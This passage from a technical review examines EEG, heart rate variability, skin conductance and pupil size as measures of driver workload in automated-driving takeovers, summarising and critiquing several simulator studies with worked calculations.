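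Reaction times were almost identical under full automation and in manual flight, although the workload ratings were 24 and 59, respectively. Reaction times alone are therefore not enough to tell a pilot with too little to do from one with too much. Some of the delay in manual flight may also have come from having to take a hand off the controls to touch the tablet.

Yiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to recognise from short stretches of EEG which of the three flights a pilot was on, so that an aircraft could adjust its automation to the pilot's state. It was right 99% of the time. But they shuffled the segments of each recording before setting some aside for the test, so the network had already been trained on other segments from the same pilot on the same flight. It may have learned to recognise the recording, for example from the position of the electrodes that day or the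 arm movements of manual flying. A fairer test would use pilots whose data was not used in training.

### Movement and the takeover

EEG suits people monitoring a machine because they mostly sit still. In the cockpit experiment, about 52 of the 60 minutes recorded in each cruise were clean enough to use. Figalová and colleagues kept 84% of the EEG segments around the sounds they played.

During a takeover, movements of the eyes, neck and jaw create voltages that can be much larger than a P3a of one microvolt. Software can remove some of this interference, and researchers discard the data that are still contaminated, but discarding even a few seconds may remove the whole takeover.

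*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* provides direct evidence of this problem. In this experiment, takeover requests woke people who had fallen asleep in an automated car. Movement or other noise prevented analysis of band power during the takeover in 13 of 96 drives, and during the period afterwards in four. Most recordings were usable, but these takeovers took 16.4 seconds on average, much longer than the few seconds an alert driver needs, so there was more data to analyse.

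Measuring the P3a also requires many sounds, so short takeovers are an even bigger problem for it than for the detection-response task. On the German test track, a novel sound came about every 11 seconds. At that rate, it would take about 140 seven-second takeovers to collect the 90 novel sounds of a single drive. Researchers could time a sound to fall within each takeover, but they would still need dozens of takeovers per person. The takeover request is also a sudden sound, and surprising events briefly raise theta power, so a burst of theta just after the request may not mean that the takeover is difficult.

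EEG is better suited to the minutes before a takeover request than to the takeover itself. A gradual rise in alpha power while the car is driving itself can indicate that the driver is becoming drowsy, and researchers can then compare how well drowsy and alert drivers take over.

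## Heart rate and skin conductance before and after a takeover request

Heart and skin sensors are easier to wear than a cap of scalp electrodes, and they can keep recording while a driver grabs the wheel. They measure bodily arousal, which mental work is only one cause of. Skin conductance responds to a takeover request within seconds, but heart rate variability takes minutes to measure well, so it may be of little use during a takeover even if it works during the automated driving beforehand.

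### How heartbeats become a workload measure

Parasympathetic nerves slow the heart and dominate at rest, while sympathetic nerves speed it up to prepare the body for action. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017) reports that the heart responds to parasympathetic nerves in less than one second and to sympathetic nerves after more than five. Heart rate can therefore rise quickly when parasympathetic activity drops, but by the time the sympathetic nerves take effect, a driver with a seven-second time budget has less than two seconds left.

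An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Each beat produces a sharp peak, and software measures the intervals between peaks. An optical sensor on the wrist or ear lobe can detect the pulse of blood under the skin instead, but movement distorts its signal more easily.

Heart rate is 60,000 divided by the average interval in milliseconds (ms). The intervals are never all the same, partly because the heart speeds up when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out. Heart rate variability is the amount of this variation. A common index is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD:

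RMSSD = √(sum of squared differences between successive intervals ÷ number of differences)

Suppose four successive intervals between heartbeats last 800, 820, 790 and 810 ms. The heart rate is 74.5 beats per minute. The differences between successive intervals are 20, −30 and 20 ms, their squares are 400, 900 and 400, and the average of the squares is 566.7. The RMSSD is the square root of that average, about 23.8 ms.

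RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, mainly reflects parasympathetic activity, which usually decreases during mental work, so RMSSD falls as heart rate rises. This relationship is not very reliable. The review *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* mentions several studies in which heart rate variability distinguished work from rest but not hard work from easy work, and some in which another index of variability rose with workload.

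The other index, SDNN, is the standard deviation of the intervals, which is 12.9 ms for the same four beats. The choice of index matters most when the heart is steadily speeding up. If 11 successive intervals fall from 800 to 700 ms in steps of 10 ms, the RMSSD is 10 ms but the SDNN is 33 ms. A takeover that quickens the pulse can therefore raise the SDNN, and a researcher could mistake this for a sign of low workload.

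### The level of skin conductance and its brief responses

Sweat glands in the palms and soles react more to a person's mental state than to heat, and the parasympathetic nerves don't reach them. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and two electrodes can measure this conductance in microsiemens. The skin conductance level changes slowly and is typically between 2 and 20 microsiemens. Brief rises above this level are called skin conductance responses, or the phasic part of the signal.

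In a doctoral thesis, Radhakrishnan (2022), in *A Psychophysiological Insight into Driver State During Highly Automated Driving*, lists typical values for these responses. They begin one to three seconds after an event, take another one to three seconds to peak, and are usually between 0.1 and 1 microsiemens high. A response to a takeover request should therefore peak two to six seconds after it. Software separates the responses from the level by using their characteristic shape, and researchers then measure their size or count them:

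responses per minute = responses above a threshold ÷ seconds recorded × 60

One extra skin conductance response during a 15-second takeover raises the response rate by four per minute, so the rate is a coarse measure of a single takeover.

Skin conductance level and skin conductance responses can move in opposite directions. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Are Electrodermal Activity-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction Robust to Varying Traffic*, analysed data from 28 people who each did six eight-minute drives in a simulator, adding two-digit numbers aloud during half of them. The sums increased the skin conductance level and the size and rate of the responses. But on the most complex road, which had denser traffic and roadworks, the level was lower and the responses were larger than on the simplest road, so a researcher using only the level would have ranked the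 hardest road as the easiest.

The drivers could also switch adaptive cruise control on and off. With it on, they had about 0.65 fewer responses per minute, a bigger difference than the 0.4 that the sums added. Automation may have lowered their workload, but they probably also chose to use it where driving was already easy.

### A memory task, then four or seven seconds' warning

Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, analysed automated driving and takeovers separately. They recruited 102 students, average age 23, for eight takeovers each in a simulator with Level 3 automation. Before each takeover, the driver spent about 90 seconds on a tablet memory task, comparing each pattern in a series with the previous one (easy version) or the one two steps back (hard version). The time budget for the takeover was four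 or seven seconds, and there was either no oncoming traffic or 15 vehicles per kilometre.

Each driver experienced all eight combinations of memory task, time budget and traffic, in an order that varied between drivers. The hazards included a cyclist, roadworks and a sensor error on a bend. Motion sickness and equipment faults reduced the 816 planned takeovers to 683.

| Stage | Comparison | Result | Partial eta squared |
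| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated driving | Hard or easy memory task | Lower heart rate variability with the hard task | 0.01 |
| Automated driving | Hard or easy memory task | Narrower spread of gaze with the hard task | 0.16 |
| Automated driving | Hard or easy memory task | Less time looking at the road with the hard task | 0.16 |
| Takeover | 4 or 7 seconds | Higher peak and average skin response with 4 seconds | 0.01 each |
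| Takeover | 4 or 7 seconds | Fewer blinks with 4 seconds | 0.01 |
| Both | Takeover or automated driving | Higher average skin response in the takeover | 0.03 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but all except the two for gaze were tiny. An effect of 0.01, about 1% of the variation, is far too small to judge how busy any one driver is. The result for heart rate variability (p = 0.023) could also be due to chance. Du and colleagues tested seven effects on each of four measures during automated driving, and 28 tests should produce one or two results below 0.05 by chance. The gaze results are much more reliable, but they partly reflect the memory task being on a tablet. People who have to concentrate harder on a tablet look at the road less, and a spoken memory task might not have had this effect.

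The skin conductance responses peaked five seconds after the request, as expected from their usual timing. The difference between the two time budgets appeared at the same point and lasted about five seconds. Drivers had reacted after 2.3 seconds on average, so most were already in control by then, and the four-second budget had expired.

The memory task had no significant effect on the heart, skin or blink measures after the request. Drivers may have stopped doing the task as soon as they heard the warning, or the emergency may have aroused them so much that a small remaining effect was impossible to detect.

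Du and colleagues sorted the takeovers by whether the driver's heart rate rose by at least two beats per minute, fell by at least two, or stayed about the same. It rose in 48% of takeovers with heavy traffic and 38% with light traffic, a significant difference. They interpret this as a sign that drivers were shutting out excess information, based on an old theory that the heart speeds up when people shut out their surroundings and slows down when they take them in.

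The evidence for this is weak. The average change in heart rate, calculated from the reported figures, was an increase of 1.9 beats per minute in light traffic and 1.7 in heavy traffic. Rises were more frequent but smaller in heavy traffic. The test of the three patterns also treated takeovers by the same driver as if they came from different drivers.

After each takeover, the drivers rated their own performance but not their workload. Neither heart rate nor skin responses correlated significantly with these ratings.

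### Monitoring, a puzzle and a car ahead

*Physiological indicators of driver workload during car-following scenarios and takeovers* (Radhakrishnan, Merat and Louw, 2022) compares physiological measures with workload ratings from an experiment at the University of Leeds. The 32 drivers used a simulator that moves with the simulated car. Half monitored the automation, as Level 2 requires. The other half searched a grid of 16 arrows on a touchscreen for the one pointing up, as Level 3 allows.

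The automated car followed another car for several minutes, at a gap of either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds. Then the lane markings faded and the driver had to take over. In half of the takeovers the other car was still ahead, and in the rest it had just turned off. The drivers then followed a car manually. They rated their workload aloud from 1 to 10 in each stage.

The analysis covered 26 drivers, 13 in each group. Radhakrishnan expressed each signal as a percentage of the driver's own value during seven minutes of rest, because people's resting values differ so much. The breathing rate in the table is an estimate from the ECG.

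| Comparison | RMSSD | Heart rate | Breathing rate | Skin responses per minute | Workload rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzle compared with monitoring | Lower (p = 0.005) | Higher (0.029) | Higher (0.001) | Higher (0.030) | No clear difference (0.28) |
| Puzzle compared with manual driving | Lower (0.001) | Higher (0.002) | Higher (0.001) | Higher (0.026) | No clear difference (0.85) |
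| Monitoring compared with manual driving | No clear difference (0.72) | No clear difference (0.55) | Lower (0.030) | No clear difference (0.80) | No clear difference (0.53) |
| Short compared with long gap, while monitoring | No clear difference (0.70) | No clear difference (0.98) | No clear difference (0.21) | No clear difference (0.84) | No clear difference (0.075) |
| Short compared with long gap, in the takeover | Not analysed | Not analysed | Not analysed | Higher, not quite significant (0.056) | Higher (0.033) |

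During automated driving, all four signals indicated that the puzzle was more demanding than monitoring, but the workload ratings did not differ significantly. Radhakrishnan suggests that drivers underestimated the workload of the puzzle. Possible differences in how the two groups used the rating scale can't fully explain the mismatch, because it also appeared when drivers in the puzzle group were compared with themselves in manual driving.

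The puzzle may also have aroused the drivers in ways they didn't count as workload. The screen showed a score to beat, with £5 promised to anyone who beat it. The skin electrodes were on two fingers of the non-dominant hand, and the screen was by the gearshift, which is on the driver's left in a British car. Right-handed drivers may therefore have tapped the screen with the hand that wore the electrodes. Tapping could have affected the skin conductance readings, but it would not explain the heart results, which came from the chest.

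During the takeover, skin responses and ratings were both higher when the car ahead was close. Only one of the two effects reached significance, but they were similar in size (partial eta squared of 0.20 and 0.23), so this is weak evidence that the measures differ. Each driver did only one takeover at each gap. As in Du and colleagues' experiment, what the driver had been doing beforehand made no significant difference to either measure. Radhakrishnan thinks the takeover may have been demanding enough to hide any effect of the puzzle, or drivers may have had time to put it aside.

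This analysis included only takeovers with a car ahead, because there is no gap to compare without one. It therefore supports the claim that a closer car makes a takeover more demanding, but it doesn't test whether takeovers are more demanding with a car ahead than without one.

### Recordings longer than the takeover

The heart measures are missing from the last row because Radhakrishnan considered 15 to 20 seconds of data too short to analyse. The conventional minimum recording for RMSSD is five minutes. Some researchers have proposed 60, 30 or 10 seconds, but the best evidence for these shorter recordings comes from people at rest.

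*Validity of (Ultra-)Short Recordings for Heart Rate Variability Measurements* (Munoz, van Roon and colleagues, 2015) compared short segments of each recording with the full four to five minutes in 3,387 adults lying down.

| Recording | Correlation with full recording, RMSSD | Correlation with full recording, SDNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One stretch of 10 seconds | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Average of three stretches of 10 seconds | 0.94 | 0.86 |
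| One stretch of 120 seconds | 0.99 | 0.96 |

They conclude that a single 10-second recording gives a valid RMSSD, although averaging several is better. *Long-term association of ultra-short heart rate variability with cardiovascular events* reports a similar correlation, 0.84, for 15 seconds of data.

These correlations mean that short recordings are good at ranking people, which is what large medical studies need, but measuring a change in one driver is harder. The spread of values that Munoz and colleagues report implies that most 10-second readings fall between 0.5 and 1.7 times the person's full-length value. A driver's RMSSD could therefore seem to drop by a third in a takeover without any real change. This is partly because a person breathing at an ordinary rate takes only one to three breaths in seven seconds, so a single deep breath can have a large effect on the result.

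Those people were also not allowed to move or talk, and nothing alarming happened to them. *Heart rate variability in police research*, a review, describes work in which short recordings of heart rate variability were acceptably reliable at the start but became less reliable as stress built up over a series of tasks, while heart rate remained reliable.

Heart rate can be calculated from only a few beats, but it responds late. In Du and colleagues' data, it differed between light and heavy traffic from 12 seconds after the request until about 27 seconds after it. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, where the request often woke the driver, average heart rate peaked in the first 30 seconds after the takeover. It was about 9.5 beats per minute higher in people woken from deeper sleep than in those who had been awake. Heart rate after a takeover therefore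 depends partly on the driver's state before it.

Responses to successive takeover requests can also overlap. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) cites earlier measurements in which the response to a request lasted about 20 seconds in skin conductance and almost 60 seconds in heart rate. If a second request comes within a minute of the first, heart rate after the second request still partly reflects the first takeover.

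### Movement, fear and mental work

Gruden and colleagues pooled 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments with 58 drivers. Steering and speed settled within eight to ten seconds of the driver taking over, while heart rate took more than ten seconds. Skin conductance was still changing when the measurements ended, at about 14 to 17 seconds. Gruden and colleagues infer that drivers stay aroused after they have the car under control and might handle a second emergency worse.

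The heart-rate result is based on a small share of the 704 takeovers. The drivers wore a wristband with an optical sensor, and movement made many of its readings unusable. Judging from the printed statistics, only about 40 takeovers had a heart rate for every two-second window, and about 100 had one for every five-second window. The takeovers with complete readings were presumably the calmer ones, with less movement, so the true responses may be larger than reported.

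Researchers can avoid some of this loss by placing the sensors carefully. Halin et al. and Du et al. put the skin electrodes on the left foot, which drivers don't use in a car with an automatic transmission. Radhakrishnan wrote software that removes parts of the signal with shapes or slopes that a real skin response wouldn't have, then fills in the gaps.

Another solution is to record the movement itself. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* describes 72 US Air Force clinicians who wore a chest strap during simulated flights with critically ill patients. The strap produced usable heart data more than 90% of the time and also measured how much the clinicians moved. Clinicians with lower RMSSD, adjusted for their resting value, gave higher NASA-TLX ratings for mental demand and time pressure. The wristband in *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study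 of takeover readiness, also records acceleration along with pulse and skin conductance.

A researcher can use a motion record to check whether vigorous steering raised a driver's pulse. The record is less useful for separating physical from mental effort, because both begin at the takeover request.

Danger and mental work have the same effect on the body, a problem that cleaner recordings also don't solve. In another of Radhakrishnan's experiments, 24 people did one manual and four automated drives. They had more skin responses per minute on narrow, fast rural roads than on urban ones. With a simple lane-keeping system in control, the rate was about 20% lower on urban roads than on rural ones. Their only side task in the automated drives was pressing a button to report whether they felt comfortable, and those who reported more discomfort tended to have more skin responses (a correlation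 of 0.46). RMSSD did not differ between the two kinds of road.

The takeover results are open to the same doubt. A time budget of four seconds rather than seven gives the driver less time to think, but also makes a crash more likely. At 40 miles per hour, a gap of half a second is about nine metres, which may be frightening without being mentally difficult. Du and colleagues tried to identify the emotion from video of drivers' faces. Because larger skin responses went with more negative expressions, the researchers concluded that the shorter warning was more stressful. But the correlation was only −0.16, and a driver with a negative expression may also have been thinking hard. A better test would keep the hazard and the time budget the same and vary only the difficulty of choosing the right manoeuvre.

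### Which signal for which stage

Radhakrishnan recommends RMSSD, heart rate and breathing rate for lasting changes in workload, such as those from a side task, and skin responses or pupil size for brief ones. Combined with the timings above, this suggests a different choice for each stage:

| Stage | Most useful signals | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated driving, at least two minutes | RMSSD and heart rate, compared with the driver's resting values | A low reading can mean relaxation or drowsiness |
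| First 10 seconds after the request | Size of the skin response | Fear and surprise also increase it |
| 10 to 60 seconds after the request | Heart rate | Steering and braking also raise it |

None of the three rows lists a measure of mental workload alone. Radhakrishnan therefore proposes combining heart and skin sensors with eye tracking and data from the car, to match a rise in arousal to what the driver was looking at and doing. Eye trackers can fail to detect the eyes when a driver bends over a phone, which is when the heart and skin sensors would be most useful.

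## Pupil size when the driver resumes control

A camera that follows a driver's gaze can also measure the pupils, which widen when the driver has to think harder. It can do this during a takeover without electrodes and without interrupting the driving. But mental work changes pupil diameter by only a few tenths of a millimetre, and light can change it about ten times as much.

### How effort widens the pupil

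The iris contains two muscles. One forms a ring around the pupil and narrows it, under the control of parasympathetic nerves. The other has fibres arranged like spokes, which widen the pupil when sympathetic nerves activate them. *Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018) describes how mental effort acts on both muscles through the locus coeruleus, a small group of brain cells that is most active when a person is alert. These cells activate the spoke-like fibres and inhibit the nerve cells that tighten the ring.

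Like heart rate and skin conductance, pupil size reflects arousal from any cause, but the timing of the widening helps a little to distinguish effort from surprise. A sudden event such as a warning tone widens the pupil briefly, with a peak after 0.5 to 1 second. Effort widens it more slowly, and the widening changes as the effort changes.

Researchers accordingly use two measures. The sustained level is the average size over many seconds or minutes. The brief response is the change around an event:

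brief response = average size shortly after the event − average size just before it

Subtracting the starting size removes differences between people and slow drifts in alertness, but it also creates a statistical problem.

### Light, blinks and gaze angle

*Cognition in the cockpit*, a study of pilot training, reports that light changes pupil size by several millimetres, while mental activity changes it by 0.1 to 0.5 mm. The pupil starts to narrow about 0.2 seconds after a light comes on but can take many seconds to recover once it goes off. If a driver enters a tunnel just as a takeover request sounds, their pupils could keep widening throughout a seven-second time budget, however easy the takeover is. Pupils also narrow when people look at something nearby, so a glance from the road to the dashboard can make them smaller even if the light stays the same.

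Software can fill the gap a blink leaves in the recording with a line between the last good value and the next one, but this doesn't remove the blink's effect on the pupil. Yoo, Ahn and Lee (2021), in *The confounding effects of eye blinking on pupillometry, and their remedy*, point out that a blink also sets off a pulse of narrowing and widening. Because blink rate changes with mental activity, this pulse can look like an effect of workload.

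The camera angle also affects measured pupil size. A round pupil seen from 20 degrees to one side looks 6% narrower horizontally. For a 4 mm pupil, that is 0.24 mm, about as much as a demanding memory task adds. Software can reduce this error, but Mathôt and Vilotijević (2022), in *Methods in cognitive pupillometry*, warn researchers never to assume that it is gone.

They advise experimenters to keep the picture and the direction of gaze constant, and to let two or three seconds pass after the event with nothing else happening. Participants should respond only after that, because even pressing a key widens the pupil. This is impossible in a takeover, because the driver has to look around and act during the seconds that the researcher wants to measure.

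### Twenty takeovers, half of them with a memory task

In *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) measured the pupils of 38 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. They kept the virtual scene at daylight brightness throughout and used an infrared driver-monitoring camera that recorded 60 times a second.

Each driver did two drives of about 35 minutes with a Level 2 system that let them take their hands off the wheel. In one drive they only monitored. In the other they also listened to a series of digits during the automated stretches and repeated aloud the digit from two places back.

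Each drive contained ten takeovers. The driver drove manually for 30 seconds and then monitored for about two minutes, until a tone sounded and a green dashboard icon began flashing red. In four of the ten takeovers, the car ahead braked sharply, with either 3 or 5 seconds to a collision. In the other six, either there was no car ahead or the car ahead didn't brake, so that drivers couldn't treat every car as a warning of an emergency.

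| Stage | Pupil without memory task | Pupil with memory task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring, no car ahead | 3.83 mm | 4.12 mm |
| Routine takeover | 3.86 mm | 4.14 mm |
| Emergency, 5 seconds to collision | 3.93 mm | 4.15 mm |
| Emergency, 3 seconds to collision | 3.92 mm | 4.14 mm |

During monitoring, the memory task widened drivers' pupils by 0.29 mm (95% interval 0.19 to 0.37). Three of the 38 drivers had slightly smaller pupils with the task, but Goodridge and colleagues estimate that 90% of drivers in general would show a similar widening.

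Their abstract describes the mean pupil size as a reliable indicator of load and its standard deviation as an unreliable one. That contrast is too sharp. The standard deviation also rose, from 0.20 to 0.24 mm, and the interval around this increase excludes zero. The difference is in consistency, since they expect only 82% of drivers to show the increase in variability. (Their later *Correction* (2026) replaces the axis values on a chart of this measure and changes nothing else.)

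Some of the 0.29 mm may not reflect mental effort. Drivers answered the memory task aloud, and making a response can widen the pupil. In the ten seconds before a request, their gaze also moved up and down less with the memory task than without it. They probably glanced at the dashboard less often, which would widen their pupils or make them appear wider on camera. These effects are unlikely to explain such a large difference, but nobody has measured how much they contribute.

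### Wider pupils in emergencies

Goodridge and colleagues averaged pupil size over the 11 seconds after the takeover request. When drivers had no memory task, their pupils were about 0.07 mm wider in emergencies than in routine takeovers. They were no wider with 3 seconds to a collision than with 5. Zhang and colleagues also didn't find wider pupils with the shorter time budget, so pupil size may be a poor guide to time pressure.

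Routine takeovers and emergencies also differed in ways that could affect pupil size even if mental workload were the same. In routine takeovers, drivers looked down more, presumably to check the dashboard, and took over with a button on the steering wheel 77% of the time. In emergencies, they looked at the road more and used the pedals 84% of the time, which takes more physical effort than pressing a button. The emergencies always involved a car ahead, but some routine takeovers did not.

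With the memory task, however, the difference between emergencies and routine takeovers disappeared. Gaze angle and viewing distance should have had much the same effect in both drives, which suggests that they don't explain the 0.07 mm by themselves. Goodridge and colleagues think the memory task had already widened the pupils so much that an emergency couldn't widen them further. If they are right, the limit is probably not anatomical, since pupils can reach about 8 mm, and Mathôt and Vilotijević consider starting sizes of 3 to 7 mm suitable for measuring responses.

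It is also unclear whether the emergencies widened the pupils through effort or fear. Goodridge and colleagues think effort is more likely, because the widening came several seconds after the driver had taken over and a reflex would have been faster. They accept that their experiment can't settle the question. An emergency can leave someone frightened for much longer than a reflex lasts, so the delay is only weak evidence of effort.

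In the table, drivers' pupils were larger on average during quiet monitoring with a memory task than during an emergency without one. This is partly because the average covers 11 seconds, while the danger lasted only a few. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that the memory task mattered about four times as much as the emergency.

### Why a wide pupil responds less

Goodridge and colleagues also measured the brief response to the request, by subtracting the average size in the half second before it from the average between 0.3 and 1.8 seconds after it. Neither the memory task nor the emergency had a clear effect on this response. The starting size did. For routine takeovers without the memory task, their results before any correction fit this line, with sizes in millimetres:

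response = 1.359 − 0.352 × starting size

A pupil that started at 3.5 mm therefore tended to widen by about 0.13 mm, and one that started at 4.2 mm tended to shrink by about 0.12 mm. At 3.83 mm, the average size during monitoring, the predicted response is only 0.01 mm. The widening caused by the tone may have been small, or glances at the flashing icon may have cancelled it out.

Part of this pattern would appear even if drivers ignored the request, because pupil size fluctuates constantly. A pupil that happens to be unusually wide at the moment of the request will probably be narrower a second later, and an unusually small one will probably be wider. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes large starting values go with small responses. Mathôt and Vilotijević caution that researchers can mistake the result for a finding about the brain.

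To correct for it, Goodridge and colleagues used a method from a study of nerve stimulation in mice by Mridha, de Gee and colleagues (2021), *Graded recruitment of pupil-linked neuromodulation by parametric stimulation of the vagus nerve*. They took stretches of monitoring in which no request occurred and measured how much the pupil changed by itself from each starting size. They fitted a curve to these changes and used it to adjust the response to each real request:

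corrected response = observed change − change expected from that starting size without a request

Suppose that, without a takeover request, pupils at 4.4 mm shrink by 0.05 mm on average and pupils at 3.6 mm grow by 0.05 mm. After a request, one driver's pupil grows from 4.4 to 4.5 mm and another's from 3.6 to 3.8 mm. The observed changes are 0.10 and 0.20 mm, but subtracting the average change expected without a request gives a corrected response of 0.15 mm for both.

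In the experiment, the correction removed only about a fifth of the relationship between starting pupil size and the response. Averaged over the conditions, each extra millimetre of starting size went with a response that was 0.325 mm smaller before the correction and 0.266 mm smaller after it. Goodridge and colleagues conclude that the state of the pupil before the request does limit the response. The correction assumes that, without the request, the pupil would have fluctuated as it did during monitoring. Drivers move their eyes more once they take over, so the correction may remove too little.

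Starting pupil size matters when the response is used to judge whether a driver has noticed a request. Suppose one driver's pupil widens from 4.0 to 4.4 mm and another's from 4.6 to 4.8 mm. The second response is half the size of the first, but the difference in starting size could explain almost all of that 0.2 mm gap. The second pupil started 0.6 mm wider, and the uncorrected slope predicts a response that is 0.6 × 0.325 = 0.195 mm smaller for that reason alone. Comparing only the responses could therefore make the second driver seem less responsive, while comparing only the final sizes could make the same driver seem more aroused.

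Goodridge and colleagues connect the result to adaptive gain theory, which says that the locus coeruleus responds most strongly to events when its background activity is moderate, and more weakly when a person is drowsy or highly aroused. The theory therefore predicts a hump-shaped curve rather than a falling line. Mridha and colleagues found such a curve in mice after making the same kind of correction. The model for the drivers included only a straight-line effect of starting pupil size, so it couldn't have revealed one. The falling line is compatible with the theory if most of the drivers were past the peak of the curve, but it provides only a weak test.

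In laboratory tasks, people with larger brief pupil responses tend to react faster, but Goodridge and colleagues found no such relationship with takeover time. They also tested how restless the pupil was just before the request, since restlessness may indicate a lapse in vigilance. The probability that more restless pupils went with slower takeovers was 94% in the most favourable of four analyses and 77% in the least favourable. They suspect that the mixture of buttons, pedals and steering hid any relationship, because these actions take different amounts of time. Analysing only the pedal takeovers would be a simple way to check this.

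### Pupils compared with drivers' ratings

If pupil size and ratings both measure workload, drivers whose pupils widen most on a hard road should also report the largest increase in workload. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (Bend, Gödker and colleagues, 2026) tested this in manual driving, using the DALI, a driving version of the NASA-TLX. Fifty people drove through three easy sections of a simulated test track and four hard ones, which had sharper bends and required more precise driving. They rated the easy and hard sections separately.

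| Measure | Easy sections | Hard sections | Correlation between its change and the change in DALI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALI rating (0–5) | 1.7 | 2.1 | – |
| Pupil diameter | 3.7 mm | 4.0 mm | −0.05 |
| Duration of each fixation | 327 ms | 341 ms | −0.29 |
| Fixations per minute | 149 | 145 | 0.25 |
| Blinks per minute | 18.5 | 17.7 | 0.11 |

Pupil size and ratings both rose on the hard sections, but the drivers whose pupils widened most were not the ones whose ratings rose most. The correlation between the two increases was −0.05. With 50 people, that is compatible with a true value between about −0.32 and 0.23, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely.

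Light may explain the average increase of 0.3 mm in pupil size during the hard sections. Bend and colleagues didn't strictly control the brightness of the scene or measure the pupils before the task, so they left pupil size out of their main analysis. If the hard sections were darker, pupils would have widened there regardless of workload. The increase is about the same as the effect of the memory task in Leeds, but that could be a coincidence.

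Bend and colleagues infer more boldly from the fixations that the DALI mainly measures the strain of taking in a crowded scene, while fixations reflect thinking. Longer fixations are supposed to indicate deeper thought, but drivers whose fixations lengthened most tended to report smaller increases in workload. The inference rests on a modest correlation, one of 15 they calculated, and the hard sections increased both visual and mental demand. An experiment that varied the two separately would be much more convincing.

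Pupil size and workload ratings have matched more closely in other research. Bend and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2022) in which people did side tasks at three levels of automation, and wider pupils accompanied higher NASA-TLX scores. They also cite Wanyan and colleagues (2014), who found that pupils were widest at medium difficulty, while NASA-TLX scores kept rising as the task got harder. If overload can make pupils shrink again, a person with moderately wide pupils could be either coping well or overloaded.

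### Pupil area before a Level 3 takeover

A measure would be most useful if it worked before the takeover request, while the car could still adjust the warning. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, recorded drivers' eyes during the last five seconds of automated driving in a Level 3 simulator. The drivers were either watching videos and answering questions or reading news and sending messages. They then had five seconds to take over, either on the open motorway or before an exit ramp.

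Wan and colleagues combined pupil area, fixation duration and the duration of the jumps between fixations into one score, intended as a rough indicator of situation awareness. A large pupil lowered the score because they took it as a sign of visual workload. Higher scores went with shorter takeover times, measured as the time until the driver pressed a button on a tablet.

Pupil area had the largest weight in the score, at 36%. The method gives more weight to measures that vary a lot and overlap little with the others. It does not use takeover time, so the large weight does not show that pupil area predicted takeover time best. Pupil area differed between the two side tasks, but the effect size was only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference could come from the screen's brightness or its distance from the eyes. Pupil size also varies with age, and the drivers ranged from young adults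 to people over 60.

A machine-learning model sorted 82% of takeover times into the right class, using the score along with the driver's age, sex and experience, the side task and the road situation. The test set was a fifth of 108 takeovers, so this probably means 18 out of 22, and the true accuracy could be from about 61% to 93%. Wan and colleagues also split the takeovers at random, so the model had probably been trained on other takeovers by the same drivers, as with the neural network that Yiu and colleagues trained on pilots' EEG. The results justify testing the score on new drivers, but they don't show that pupil size before a request can forecast a slow takeover.

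### What a car's own camera could infer

Outside the simulator, a camera system would first need a baseline for each driver. On the easy sections of the test track, pupil size had a standard deviation of 0.4 mm between people, which is more than the 0.29 mm that the memory task added in Leeds. A single reading of 4.1 mm could come from a busy driver or from a relaxed one with naturally wide pupils.

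The car would also have to account for light. Goodridge and colleagues recommend combining pupil size with data from sensors that measure the surroundings. This could work on an overcast day on an open motorway, where the light changes slowly. It would be much harder under trees or in oncoming headlights, because the light that reaches the eye depends on where the driver is looking as well as how bright it is outside.

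In steady light, a camera could plausibly detect that a driver's pupils have been wider than usual for a minute or two. This would help detect side tasks that leave the eyes on the road, such as a difficult phone call, which gaze data alone could miss. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates car safety, expects collision warnings or automatic braking to allow at least 200 ms for the slower reactions of a distracted driver. A system that relied on pupil size to decide when to allow this extra time would miss about one driver in ten, even if it worked as well as in the simulator. It also couldn't distinguish a difficult phone call from an upsetting one, or from the effect of a strong coffee.

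Missing data would also be a problem. Wan and colleagues had drivers wear eye-tracking glasses but could use the recordings of only 27 of the 42. They doubt that such complex equipment suits mass-market cars and suggest smartwatches instead, although movement disturbs those as well. But Goodridge and colleagues, who used a dashboard camera in Leeds, excluded only three of 41 people, and not all of them because of the camera.

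During the takeover itself, pupil size measured by a camera would reveal very little about an individual driver. Average pupil size differed by 0.07 mm between emergency and routine takeovers, across hundreds of takeovers in constant daylight. Gaze direction is easier to interpret, and the same camera can record whether the driver has looked at the braking car.

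## Whether measured workload predicts how well people take over

Designers of driver-monitoring systems want to measure workload because they expect a heavily loaded driver to take over badly. They assume that load changes takeover performance, which experimenters can test by giving drivers harder side tasks. They also assume that a workload measurement made before the takeover request predicts how a particular driver will do, which can be false even if load changes performance on average.

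Workload can slow takeovers without reliably predicting which drivers will be slow. If a phone call slows every driver by 0.2 seconds, but takeover times on the same road differ by up to two seconds between drivers, detecting the call does little to identify the slow ones. Workload ratings can also predict slow takeovers that workload doesn't cause. For example, novices might find every task hard and also react late, even if an easier task wouldn't make them any faster.

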